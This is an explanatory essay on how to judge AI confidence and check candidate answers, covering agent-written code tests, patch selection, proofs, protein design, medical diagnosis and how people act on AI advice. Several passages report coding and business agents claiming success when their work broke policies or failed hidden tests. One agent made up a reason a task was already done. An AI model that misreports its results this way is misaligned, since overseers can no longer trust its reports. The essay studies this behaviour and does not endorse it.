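| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 86% | 67% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 74% | 56% | 12% |
| Example test | 95% | 80% | 67% | 3% |

Passing a test written by GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5 is about as strong evidence that a patch is correct as passing the example test. Failing one is much weaker evidence that the patch is wrong, because these tests reject so many correct patches. An engineer who discards every fix that fails an agent's test may well discard the correct one.

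A single test can both accept wrong patches and reject right ones. For a bug in the web server Caddy, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a test that failed on the broken program and passed on the reference repair. But the test ignored the order of a list of network addresses, which the official tests check, so it accepted a wrong patch. It also required an error message for an empty setting, which neither the bug report nor the official tests require, so it rejected a right one. On only 9% of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's tests reproduced the bug, accepted every right patch and rejected every wrong one. That was the best result of any agent, but the standard is very strict because each task had an average of 45 right and 89 wrong patches. Lu and colleagues had also removed the tasks for which agents consistently wrote tests that reproduced the problem, so agents' tests for everyday bugs are probably better.

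Agents also run a project's existing tests as they work. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) replayed about 6,000 runs by eight open models and checked the patch at each step with tests that the agent never saw. In about 30% of the runs where the agent's own tests passed, the patch still failed the hidden tests. Agents that kept working after a pass repaired some patches and broke others. DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke more than it repaired, so stopping at the first pass would have raised its success rate by 1.7 percentage points.

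In the same experiments, the researchers asked Qwen3.6-27B at its first passing test whether to submit the patch, and it agreed in 6–7% of cases. When it carried on, the patch was already correct in 61–72% of cases. Agents may therefore overestimate their chances of success and still keep working on a finished patch, although the two findings come from different models.

### Sampling until something passes

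*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that having an agent generate patches until one passes cannot make up for an imperfect test. Each new attempt may produce a correct patch, but it may also produce a wrong one that passes the test.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula. Let *a* = *p t* be the chance that an attempt is right and passes, and *s* = *p t* + (1 − *p*) *f* the chance that it passes at all. The process ends with a right patch on attempt *k* if the first *k* − 1 attempts fail the test and the next one is right and passes, which has probability (1 − *s*)^(*k* − 1) × *a*. Adding this up over *N* attempts gives

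*S* = (*a* / *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*).

With more attempts, the second factor approaches 1, so the limit is the first factor, the chance that a passing patch is correct, which doesn't depend on *N*. With a 30% prior and the example test, the process delivers a correct patch 29% of the time with one attempt, 54% with up to three and 67% with ten or more. With a 2% prior, the limit is 9%. Fifty attempts at that problem would include at least one correct patch 64% of the time, but an incorrect one usually passes first.

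A weak model therefore cannot always match a strong one by making more attempts. A model that is right 70% of the time on its first attempt beats the 30% model in the example, however many attempts the weaker one makes. Stroebl and colleagues found that on short programming exercises, some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because too many of their programs that passed the basic tests failed a more thorough set.

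If wrong patches do damage, extra attempts can make things worse. Suppose that each attempt has a 30% chance of producing a correct patch for 80 of 100 bugs, and a 2% chance for the other 20. Accepting a correct patch earns one point and accepting a wrong one loses one. With the example test, the average score is 0.08 for one attempt per bug, rises to 0.14 for up to four, and falls to 0.11 for up to twenty. By the fifth attempt, most of the easier bugs already have an accepted patch, and most patches that pass the test for the remaining hard bugs are wrong. If the penalty for a wrong patch is high enough, the best number of attempts is zero. In the experiments of Stroebl and colleagues, when the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number was at most five for all four models in the main comparison.

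The two papers measure different things, which is why they seem to disagree about whether weaker or stronger models get more wrong code past tests. Stroebl and colleagues report the share of passing programs that are wrong, which is higher for weaker models. Iyengar reports the share of wrong programs that pass, which is *f* in the formula and is higher for stronger models. On the same exercises, *f* ranged from 1.5% for the small model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but a fixed set of tests catches a smaller share of them. A team that switches to a better model should therefore measure *f* again for its tests.

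A second test raises the limit if its errors are independent of the first test's errors. Passing two independent tests like the one in the example would raise a 30% prior to 91% and a 2% prior to 32%. Real checks often miss the same errors. In Iyengar's analysis of data on mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight language models acting as judges. If an agent misreads a bug report and writes two tests based on that misreading, the second may add little to the first.

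Strict checking also helps little when there is only one candidate. On real software bugs, a single patch from one agent was correct 32.5% of the time. When a language model screened the patches and rejected those it rated below 50%, the agent delivered a correct patch only 25.1% of the time, because the screen also rejected correct patches and the agent made no second attempt.

Some problems remain unsolved even after many attempts. In Rathnasuriya and Yang's experiments, each model made 50 attempts at each of 378 short exercises and failed to solve between about 45 and 90 of them.

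### The same wrong patch every time

Self-consistency would mean trusting a patch that an agent produces repeatedly. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, ran four agents five times on each of 50 real software bugs and counted how often they submitted a patch and how often it worked. A silent failure is a bug for which an agent submits a patch in all five runs but none of the patches works.

| Model | Runs with a patch | Runs with a working patch | Silent failures (of 50 bugs) |
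|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 |

GPT-5 always submitted a patch, so judging only by completed runs would have ranked it above Gemini, even though Gemini fixed more bugs. Gemini's failures were easier to notice because it often submitted nothing.

The wrong patches in a silent failure also resembled one another, which suggests that the agent misread the bug in the same way each time. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, GPT-5's wrong patches to the same bug averaged 0.85, compared with 0.53 for patches to different bugs. Patches to the same bug would probably score higher anyway, since they usually touch the same code. Still, for most bugs, an agent succeeded in all five runs or in none, so repeating the run rarely corrected a mistake. All four models failed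 in every run on eight of the bugs.

Mehta tried two instructions intended to prevent misreadings. Asking GPT-5 to explain the bug before editing any code raised its success rate from 44.4% to 46.0%. Asking it to write a failing test first instead lowered the rate to 44.0%, but reduced silent failures from 19 to 16.

Agents also tend to submit changes when there is nothing to fix, so a proposed patch is very weak evidence that the code needs one. When Mehta applied the correct repair in advance and then gave agents the original bug report, they still edited the code in 60–90% of runs, depending on the model. If a colleague had already stopped the timeouts by restoring the query, an agent might well still propose a fix.

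### Choosing among patches

When an agent has produced several patches, someone or something must choose one. A useful way to compare methods is the share of the possible improvement that each achieves:

(method − random choice) / (perfect choice − random choice).

A score of 0% means the method does no better than picking at random, and 100% means it finds a correct patch whenever there is one.

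*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods of choosing among candidate patches for 500 real bugs. Two Qwen models each wrote 16 patches per bug. For Qwen3-Coder, a randomly chosen patch was right 39.6% of the time, and at least one of the 16 was right for 65.6% of the bugs, which is the most any method could reach. The best method chose a correct patch for 54.2% of the bugs, closing 56% of the gap between random and perfect choice.

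| Method | Qwen3-Coder | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist written for the bug | 56% | 63% |
| Direct rating of each patch | 41% | 50% |
| Similarity to a patch by a stronger model | 38% | 43% |
| Generated tests | 36% | 38% |
| Similarity to the other 15 patches | 31% | 37% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes the checklist, or rubric, by exploring the project's code and listing what a good patch should do, giving each item a weight from 1 to 3. GPT-5 then marks each item as met or not met, and the patch's score is the weighted share of items it meets. For the timeout, one item might require the repair to make the slow query fast again, which Fix C would not do, and another might require it to leave unrelated settings alone.

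A checklist gives partial credit, so it can separate patches that all pass or all fail a test. It also doesn't have to run, whereas a generated test is useless if it crashes for an unrelated reason. The results of Lu and colleagues show how often even working tests reject good patches. The checklists had faults too. GPT-5 examined patches that passed the official tests but scored poorly on the checklist. It judged 54% of the objections useful, such as those pointing out a missed root cause, and the other 46% of little use, for example because they required one particular repair.

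Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 are much stronger than the Qwen models that wrote the patches, so part of the improvement comes from using better judges.

Another approach is to combine several patches. *A Single Patch Is Not Enough* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes PatchFusion, a program that makes its choices without tests or a language model. It groups patches that change similar code, picks a representative from the best-supported group, and then keeps only the individual edits that recur in several patches. The next table compares it with other methods on patches from six agents for 500 bugs in Python projects, and from seven models for 300 bugs in other programming languages.

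| Method | Python bugs | Bugs in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| PatchFusion | 69% | 47% |
| Patch most similar to the others | 27% | 13% |
| Language model picks from the list | 15% | 3% |
| Project's existing tests, then a vote | 7% | 19% |
| Language model writes a merged patch | −129% | −58% |

In one case, a Django command started a database program with an empty set of environment variables, and the repair required two changes. All six agents failed, but three got the first change right and three got the second right. PatchFusion combined the two changes and fixed the bug, which no method that picks a whole patch could have done. But such cases are rare. Without the final step of combining changes, PatchFusion would still have closed 60% of the gap on the Python bugs, so most of its advantage comes from choosing the right patch.

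The language model in the last row, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did much worse than a random choice when it was allowed to write a merged patch. For 96 of the 500 Python bugs, its patch did not fit the existing code. For 92, it wrote a new patch that failed although a working one was on the list. When the model was asked to pick one of the patches instead, it did only slightly better than chance.

The shares in the two tables are not directly comparable, because the patches and the judges differ. In the second comparison, a random patch was already right for 388 of the 500 Python bugs and a perfect choice would have fixed 443, so there was little room for improvement. Pairwise judging by a language model is hard to compare with these methods, because we would need the success rate of a perfect choice from the same patches to express the gain from Singh and colleagues' tournament as a share of the gap.

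Fusion suits patches that are variations on one repair. Fixes A, B and C assume different causes, so they share few edits, and a combination of all three would be hard to learn from even if the timeouts stopped. A checklist suits them better. The engineer can ask a strong model to write one from the symptoms and the code before showing it any of the fixes, so that a plausible-looking fix cannot influence its requirements.

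## Checking candidates in medicine, mathematics and research

How much the engineer needs a ranking depends on the check available. Suppose the engineer could test each fix on a copy of the service and know for certain, in one minute, whether it removes the cause. Testing would then take 1.25 minutes on average in the best order and 2.75 in the worst, so a good ranking would save 1.5 minutes instead of 18.5. Checks in mathematics are sometimes almost this quick and conclusive. In medicine and research, they take more effort and leave more doubt. A ranking saves more when each check takes more effort, and prior confidence matters more when the result is inconclusive.

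### Proofs that a program can check

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step is valid, so in practice it rejects wrong proofs. If a model completes a valid proof in 2% of independent attempts, it has a 98% chance of completing at least one in 200 attempts. With the same 2% success rate, the imperfect code test in the previous section limited the chance of a correct result to 9%.

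Confidence still helps to decide where to direct effort. If one proof strategy succeeds in 2% of attempts and another in 20%, they take an average of 50 and 5 attempts to succeed. Mistaking one for the other wastes computing time, but it cannot produce a false theorem. Rejection is less informative than acceptance, because a formal proof can fail over one small missing step. Someone then has to judge whether the idea is worth repairing, which a reliable confidence estimate would make easier.

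*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) mentions two famous problems that AI agents have solved: the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and a conjecture about percolation, the way random connections link up across a grid. Both solutions have formal proofs, so mathematicians don't need to know how confident the agents were.

### Graders and answer keys

An informal proof, written for human readers, needs a grader, either a person or a model. Graders can reject valid proofs and accept invalid ones, and a success rate is hard to interpret without both error rates. Solving the previous section's formula for the share that passes a test gives the share of proofs that are valid,

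*p* = (accepted − *f*) / (*t* − *f*),

where the grader accepts a share *t* of valid proofs and a share *f* of invalid ones.

Suppose a grader accepts 90% of valid proofs and 20% of invalid ones. If it accepts 41% of a model's proofs, only 30% of the model's proofs are valid. If none were valid, the grader would still accept 20%. Adding graders helps only if they make different mistakes, and the model judges in Iyengar's analysis often made the same ones.

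Chandra and colleagues avoided graders in their own test of 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. Each problem ends in numbers that are hard to guess, and a program compares them with an expert's solution. GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run code, solved 49 of the 50. Several other apparent errors were due to subtle mistakes in the experts' solutions, which the researchers found after consulting the experts who had supplied those problems. Astra was right in every such case.

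Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose 5% of the key's answers are wrong, independently of the model's errors. When a model that is right half the time disagrees with the key, the model is right in only about 5% of cases. For a model that is right 98% of the time, the figure is 71%, so a disagreement is a better reason to recheck the key than to dismiss the model's answer.

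*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found many such errors in six widely used physics tests. For three of the tests, physicists examined 152 answers from GPT-5.6 Sol that had been marked wrong. Four were wrong. For the other 148, the question or reference solution was faulty, or the automatic marker had rejected a correct answer. One marker gave no credit for *P*/(3√6) because the answer key had √6*P*/18, which is equal to it.

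On a test of condensed matter theory, correcting the questions and solutions raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 61% to 87%, so the original marks would have made a well-calibrated model look badly overconfident. But the audit was also biased, because for four of the six tests the physicists examined only questions where every attempt had been marked wrong. They therefore could not find wrong answers that had been marked correct on those tests.

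### Screening proteins in the laboratory

Laboratory tests take much longer than running a proof checker, but one batch can cover hundreds of candidates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes how GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to attach to five targets, some involved in cancer or immune disease. The model wrote code that generated the proteins' shapes. Specialised models then proposed the sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and helped choose which candidates to make.

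Of 322 candidate proteins tested, 35 (11%) bound to their target, according to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026). All of them had already passed a computer screening, so roughly nine out of ten that passed failed to bind. The original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported higher rates. OpenAI points out that such rates depend on how strictly researchers filter the designs and how they define binding.

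With a ranking this weak, the practical solution is to test many candidates. If each had an independent 11% chance of success, testing 26 would give a 95% chance of at least one success. At 3% each, the same assurance would require 99 candidates. Because the laboratory tests them together, their order within the batch hardly matters, but someone still has to decide which designs to include.

OpenAI's other experiments had very different success rates.

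| Task | Candidates tested | Share that bound |
|---|---|---|
| New shapes for five targets | 322 | 11% |
| Sequences for three new shapes | 107 | 13% |
| New sequences for known binders to PD-1 | 59 | 14% |
| New sequences for known binders to VEGF-A | 42 | 62% |
| New sequences for known binders to MDM2 | 88 | 85% |
| Redesigned small antibodies | 182 | 70% |

Using each task's success rate as the forecast for all its candidates would produce a pooled AUROC of 0.84 on these 800 candidates. But, as with the easy and hard questions earlier, these forecasts would not help a laboratory choose 50 of the 322 candidates in the first row.

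### Choosing a test that separates two diagnoses

A doctor can seldom test for every possible condition at once, so they work from a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the patient's findings, usually with the most likely first. The doctor chooses the next test based on how well its result would distinguish between these conditions, then uses the result to revise the list.

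The patient from the first section has a fever and pain in the lower right of the abdomen. To show the method with invented figures, suppose appendicitis has a 60% chance and a kidney stone 40%, and two tests behave as follows:

| Result | If appendicitis | If kidney stone |
|---|---|---|
| Raised white blood cell count | 80% | 60% |
| Blood in the urine | 20% | 80% |

Of 100 such patients, 44 have blood in the urine, 32 of them with a kidney stone and 12 with appendicitis. Finding blood therefore raises the chance of a stone from 40% to 73%. Of the 56 patients without blood in the urine, 48 have appendicitis and 8 have a stone, so the chance of appendicitis rises from 60% to 86%. Choosing the more likely diagnosis after the urine test is right for 32 + 48 = 80 patients, compared with 60 without any test. Using the white cell count instead is right for only 64, because both conditions often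 raise the count.

The best test depends on how much its result would differ between the rival diagnoses, which the confidence in each diagnosis doesn't show. A good test can also make up for a poor ranking. If a model had given the two diagnoses equal confidence, the urine test would still have led to the same choice. But if appendicitis really had a 90% chance before the test, it would still be the likelier diagnosis, at 69%, after blood was found in the urine. Someone who started from equal confidences would then wrongly give a kidney stone an 80% chance.

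Some models choose diagnostic tests well. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), OpenAI's o1-preview proposed the next test in published teaching cases. Physicians judged the choice correct in 87.5% of cases and unhelpful in 1.5%.

Microsoft has built a system that works through a case step by step, simulating a panel of clinicians. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports that it was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. The tests it chose also had lower estimated costs (International Business Times UK, *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, 2026). These results come from a simulation, in which the system had a success rate of 83% (Fox News, *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test*, 2026).

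### How good the lists are

The next table shows how often a model's list contained the right diagnosis and how often that diagnosis came first. The figures for o1-preview come from 143 published teaching cases. The others come from *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025), which tested CaBot, a system that searches medical literature before it writes a list. For this test, CaBot used GPT-5.4 and read referral letters for patients whom earlier doctors had failed to diagnose.

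| System and cases | On the list | First on the list |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, teaching cases | 78% | 52% |
| CaBot, 26 patients with a later diagnosis | 50% | 46% |
| CaBot, 46 patients with only a suggested diagnosis | 72% | 46% |

When o1-preview's list contained the right diagnosis, that diagnosis came first about two thirds of the time. The order was therefore informative, but a doctor who considered only the first entry would have missed about a third of the right diagnoses that the lists contained. For the 26 patients with a later diagnosis, CaBot put the right one first in 12 of the 13 lists that named it. Some referral letters already mentioned the diagnosis. In 26 cases where they did not, CaBot named it in eight and put it first in six.

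Better evidence improves the lists. Buckley and colleagues gave two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, the findings from 377 teaching cases in stages and asked for ten ranked diagnoses at each stage. After the first stage, o3's list contained the right diagnosis in 27% of cases. By the fifth, that share had risen by 28 percentage points. The average rank of the right diagnosis improved by only 0.30 places from the first stage to the last. The new findings seem to have helped mainly by adding the right diagnosis to the list, although correct diagnoses added late may have entered near the bottom, which would hide some improvement in the ranking.

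These scores also depend on graders. The model that marked Buckley and colleagues' teaching cases agreed with physicians on 86% of a separate set of lists. Two physicians who marked o1-preview's lists agreed with each other on 84%. A difference of a few points between two systems may therefore be weak evidence that one is better.

The o1-preview study also used 76 real emergency cases. The model gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of them, compared with 55% and 50% for two experienced doctors, according to Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?*. The researchers emphasise in KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) that the model worked from text alone, whereas doctors also use images, sounds and a patient's behaviour.

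Accurate lists don't guarantee accurate confidence in each entry. Multi-Answer RLCR achieved good calibration on diagnosis without much better discrimination between right and wrong answers. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a model was slightly underconfident overall. In most conditions it was right every time, with an average confidence of 75–85%. The exception was a set of cases with conflicting signs of Alzheimer's disease and depression, where it was right in four of nine trials, with an average confidence of 76% when right and 70% when wrong. Nine trials are too few for a firm conclusion, but they show how a model can be overconfident about close rivals even when its overall average looks good.

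*DDx-TRACE* (2026) tracks a model's confidence throughout a diagnostic investigation. The model starts with a patient's history, requests one brain or spine scan at a time, and after each request gives four diagnoses with probabilities that total 100%. Some models reached plausible diagnoses without scans that physicians considered essential, and some revised their probabilities poorly.

One of its measures adds the probability a model puts on acceptable diagnoses and subtracts the probability it puts on the others, which rewards overconfidence. If two rival diagnoses have true chances of 60% and 40%, a model that states those chances scores 0.04 on average, while one that puts 100% on the first scores 0.20. The measure can show whether a model favours acceptable diagnoses, but a model trained on it would learn to state extreme confidences.

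### Giving physicians a list

A good list helps patients only if doctors use it well. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, had 101 radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. A control group worked alone, and three other groups each received advice from GPT-4, now an old model, in a different form. The last column shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 when its only or first suggestion was wrong.

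| Form of advice | GPT-4's accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy (95% confidence interval) | Followed a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% first, 80% anywhere | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

In three of the 20 cases, GPT-4 listed the right diagnosis below a wrong first entry. Radiologists could have found it lower in those lists, but they usually followed the first entry when it was wrong.

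It is less clear that reasoning is a better format than a list. GPT-4's first suggestion was right more often when it wrote out its reasoning, so the radiologists who saw the reasoning also received better advice. On cases where all the formats were equally right or wrong, radiologists were correct 96% of the time with the list and 94% with the reasoning. After Spitzer and colleagues accounted for differences in the radiologists' experience and background, the advantage of reasoning over the list also shrank to 3.9 points, which could be due to chance.

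*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a much larger gain among medical students. Of the 68 students in the trial, those with access to a model put the right diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. In a case of a rare blood-vessel disease, the figures were 85% and zero. Students may benefit more because they have less knowledge to weigh against the model's advice, whether that advice is right or wrong.

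*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* notes that other trials have had mixed results. Parsons (2026), in *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems*, describes a 2024 study in which ChatGPT alone diagnosed complex cases better than physicians who could consult it. Parsons, a physician, adds that treatment decisions often involve several reasonable options, so even when the diagnosis is certain, a doctor may be left with candidate treatments that no test can decide between.

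### Ranking research proposals

A research proposal may take months or years to check, which makes a good ranking very valuable but hard to evaluate. Suppose a funder ranks 40 proposals and pursues the top ten, and six succeed. If four of the other 30 would have succeeded, the ranking was excellent, with a success rate of 60% at the top and 13% below. If 18 of the 30 would have succeeded, the rate was 60% in both groups and the ranking was worthless. The funder sees six successes in ten either way, so to measure the ranking it would have to pursue some of the lower-ranked proposals, preferably chosen at random.

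Ebadian and colleagues planted a flaw in one of two experiment plans so that they would know which was sounder. They found that leading models can often spot a bad plan. However, a sound plan may still lead to nothing interesting.

Chandra and colleagues make a similar distinction for physics. Physicists must build a theory, choose a good question about it and turn the question into a calculation before there is an answer to check. GPT-6 Astra's 98% applies only to the calculation. In the team's experience, agents that propose their own problems dwell on details that people find uninteresting and are poor at switching to a related but easier problem. The team says it cannot quantify these impressions.

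### When nothing reports the error

Business tasks can be harder to check than research, because work that appears finished may break a rule. Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, created a fictional company in Odoo, a program that manages orders, stock and staff. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both now several releases old, wrote code to carry out 20 tasks. One task was to supply two customers with chairs within their deadlines and budgets while keeping a profit margin of at least 25%. A separate program compared the company's records with the correct result.

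Claude reliably scored above 80% on ten easy initial tasks, but both agents broke down as the number of constraints grew. They almost always reported success, whatever the outcome. In one task, the policy was to order only from American suppliers. The agent chose suppliers with words such as "American" or "Northern" in their names, although the records listed each supplier's country. In another, it had to discard water-damaged circuit boards. It assumed they were in a refrigerator, found no refrigerator in the records, and concluded that someone had already thrown them away.

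Ivanov and colleagues suggest that the agents were overconfident because they received uneven feedback. A misspelled field name produces an error message at once, but Odoo accepts an order from the wrong supplier without an error. An agent that has learned to treat working code as success will report success in both tasks. The explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it. A follow-up study could have the software flag broken policies and check whether the agents' reports became more accurate.

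Fix C could mislead the engineer in the same way, because the error messages may stop while the slow query remains. Before trying any fix, the engineer can decide what else must change if it removes the cause, such as the query time, and measure that too.

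## What people do with several suggestions and stated confidence

A good ranking saves time only if it changes what the engineer does. If the engineer always starts with the first fix listed, a confidence of 20% beside it makes no difference. Researchers have tested how people respond to several answers at once, to stated confidence and to explanations. Most of these experiments used older models, but people's habits probably change more slowly than models do.

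### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Reliance is appropriate when a person accepts right outputs and rejects wrong ones. Researchers can't measure any of these just by counting how often people agree with a model, because they also need to know which outputs were right.

Suppose an assistant proposes the right fix in 70 of 100 incidents, and two engineers, Ana and Ben, each accept 80 of its 100 proposals. Ana accepts all 70 right fixes and 10 of the 30 wrong ones, so she over-relies on a third of the wrong fixes and never under-relies. Ben, with the same agreement rate, accepts 50 right fixes and all 30 wrong ones, so he over-relies on every wrong fix and under-relies on 29% of the right ones.

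Agreement with AI advice also includes cases where the person would have chosen the same answer without help. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, therefore asked people for an answer before showing them any advice. When the advice contradicted that answer, they measured how often people switched to correct advice and how often they kept a correct answer against wrong advice. In one comparison, agreement with the AI rose from 80% to 85% when the number of AI advisers grew from one to five, but neither the rate of switching to correct advice nor the rate of keeping a correct answer clearly changed.

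Reported trust is an even less direct measure. People may accept wrong answers from an assistant they distrust because they lack time or knowledge, or check everything from one they trust.

### One answer or several

Showing several answers to the same question could warn people that a model is unsure. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed 19 people at a university one GPT-4 answer to a question, ten answers, and ten answers with similar passages highlighted. Questionnaires about trust and workload showed no statistically significant differences, but a study this small could easily miss a moderate effect.

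In interviews, some participants said they took agreement among the ten answers as a sign of reliability, but such agreement can be misleading. One question was which of three girls has an elder brother. Keira is the oldest child in her family and has a brother, Clarissa is the youngest in hers and also has a brother, and Olive is the youngest in hers and has a sister. The correct answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten answers began by naming Keira.

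In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) ran a larger experiment with 252 people. Each participant guessed which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then read one, two or three passages based on ChatGPT's answers. Some passages gave the right answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. When all the passages agreed, nearly everyone who had guessed differently switched, whether the passages were right (36 of 38 people) or wrong (18 of 19).

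When three passages split two to one, fewer people switched to the majority's answer. When the majority was right, 71% of the 38 people who had guessed wrong switched to its answer. When the majority was wrong, 69% of the 16 people who had guessed right switched. Disagreement therefore reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance by about as much, though both groups were small.

Lee and colleagues also tested how well participants understood the passages. After adjusting for the share of correct passages, they found slightly higher scores when two passages disagreed (by about 0.11 standard deviations) and no clear effect with three. Without that adjustment, average scores were similar whether or not the passages were consistent, so this benefit is uncertain. Participants did worse on the main question when a wrong passage came first, which suggests that the order of a list matters even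 when people read all of it.

### Advice from several AI systems

An engineer could also ask several different assistants about the timeout. Tsuchiya and Baba tested this kind of advice with 260 people. Each person made 50 predictions on one of three questions: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed-dater would want to meet a partner again. They received advice from one, three or five AI systems. These were simple prediction programs, each right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o put the reasons for their predictions into words.

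Three advisers were somewhat better than one. Average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% on the dating task, but there was no clear change on the reoffending task. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

Whether the advisers agreed had a much larger effect on what people did. The table covers only panels of three, in cases where the participant's first answer differed from the majority's.

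| Task | Switched to a right majority: unanimous panel | Switched to a right majority: divided panel | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: unanimous panel | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: divided panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

Unanimity made people more likely to follow the panel whether it was right or wrong. On income, they gave up a right answer 79% of the time when all three advisers contradicted it, compared with 40% when one adviser agreed with them. Some participants said the majority seemed more likely to be right, and others said they felt they had to go along with it. In a follow-up with another 88 people, presenting the advisers in a more human-like way had no effect on average performance.

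Following a unanimous panel is often sensible, because agreement can be evidence. But when the panel contradicted a participant's first answer, the final answer was right only 53–57% of the time after unanimous advice and 47–51% after divided advice, a difference that was significant only for income. With five advisers, people improved on their first answers when the panel split four to one, but not when it split three to two. So an engineer who consults five assistants may get a close vote that doesn't help.

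Agreement can also reinforce a mistake that the user has already made. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players in a tournament. Each team gave an answer, saw suggestions from two AI systems, each with a confidence and an explanation, and then gave a final answer. One team correctly answered nitrogen when asked which element lies midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One system gave the same answer with 87% confidence, while the other made an arithmetic mistake and gave carbon with 93% confidence. The team kept its answer.

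The teams did better than the players or the AI systems alone. They failed to adopt a right suggestion in 3.9% of cases and gave up a right answer for a wrong suggestion in 1.7%. But when one of the systems agreed with a team's wrong first answer, the team failed to adopt a right suggestion in 64.5% of cases. An engineer who already suspects a shortage of connections could likewise read fix B as confirmation and pay less attention to A. When a team and a system disagreed, using the system's stated confidence to decide between them was close to guessing.

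### Choosing among versions of code

None of these experiments gave people several different solutions that one model offered with equal confidence. The nearest test is *HILDE* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025), in which 18 programmers completed two tasks with an ordinary coding assistant and two with a new one, also called HILDE. For each request, the ordinary assistant offered up to five complete versions of the code without indicating which was more likely to be right.

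Five programmers thought code was more likely to be correct if it was repeated across the versions. One of them, who called a repeated pattern "the only true way to do this", also chose the first version almost every time. For storing passwords, every version the ordinary assistant suggested used a fast scrambling method that makes stolen passwords easy to guess, and every solution written with it was insecure. The study didn't compare five versions with one, or an unranked list with a ranked one, so it didn't test the effect of equal assurance.

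HILDE instead highlights a few points in the code where a different choice would matter. The programmer can open a list of alternatives at each point, with a short explanation of how each one differs. For the password, the alternatives included slower methods that resist guessing.

Programmers left 31% fewer security faults with HILDE than with the ordinary assistant, an average of 2.67 compared with 3.89. They spent 76 seconds on each suggestion before accepting it with HILDE and 36 seconds with the ordinary assistant. They also took about two minutes longer per task with HILDE, though this difference was just short of statistical significance. They were equally confident in their solutions with both assistants, so the improvement would not have shown up in a survey of their confidence.

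Highlighting the tokens a model is uncertain about may not be enough on its own. Anaya González and colleagues cite an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which it gave programmers no advantage over unmarked code. A model can be uncertain about a harmless choice, such as a variable name, yet almost certain about a common but insecure function. HILDE therefore uses another model to estimate how much each alternative would change the program. This requires extra computing for every suggestion, and HILDE still missed some faults. When asked to restrict access to one folder, none of its users closed a loophole involving links to files outside that folder.

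### How finely to show uncertainty

An answer can be right in most respects and uncertain in one, so a single confidence figure may hide the part that needs checking. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested more detailed displays of uncertainty with 192 people. Each participant answered eight hard medical questions using prepared answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty. The other groups saw either one figure for the whole answer, a figure for each step of the argument, or red shading on individual words.

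More detailed information about the model's confidence didn't make people more cautious. Shading individual words by confidence made participants agree with the model more often, although half its answers were wrong. A confidence figure for the whole answer or for each step didn't change how often they agreed, but it made them less confident in their own answers. People who saw a figure for each step also did fewer web searches and opened fewer of the links provided. They seem to have relied on the model's uncertainty instead of outside evidence, which is risky when the model is confidently wrong.

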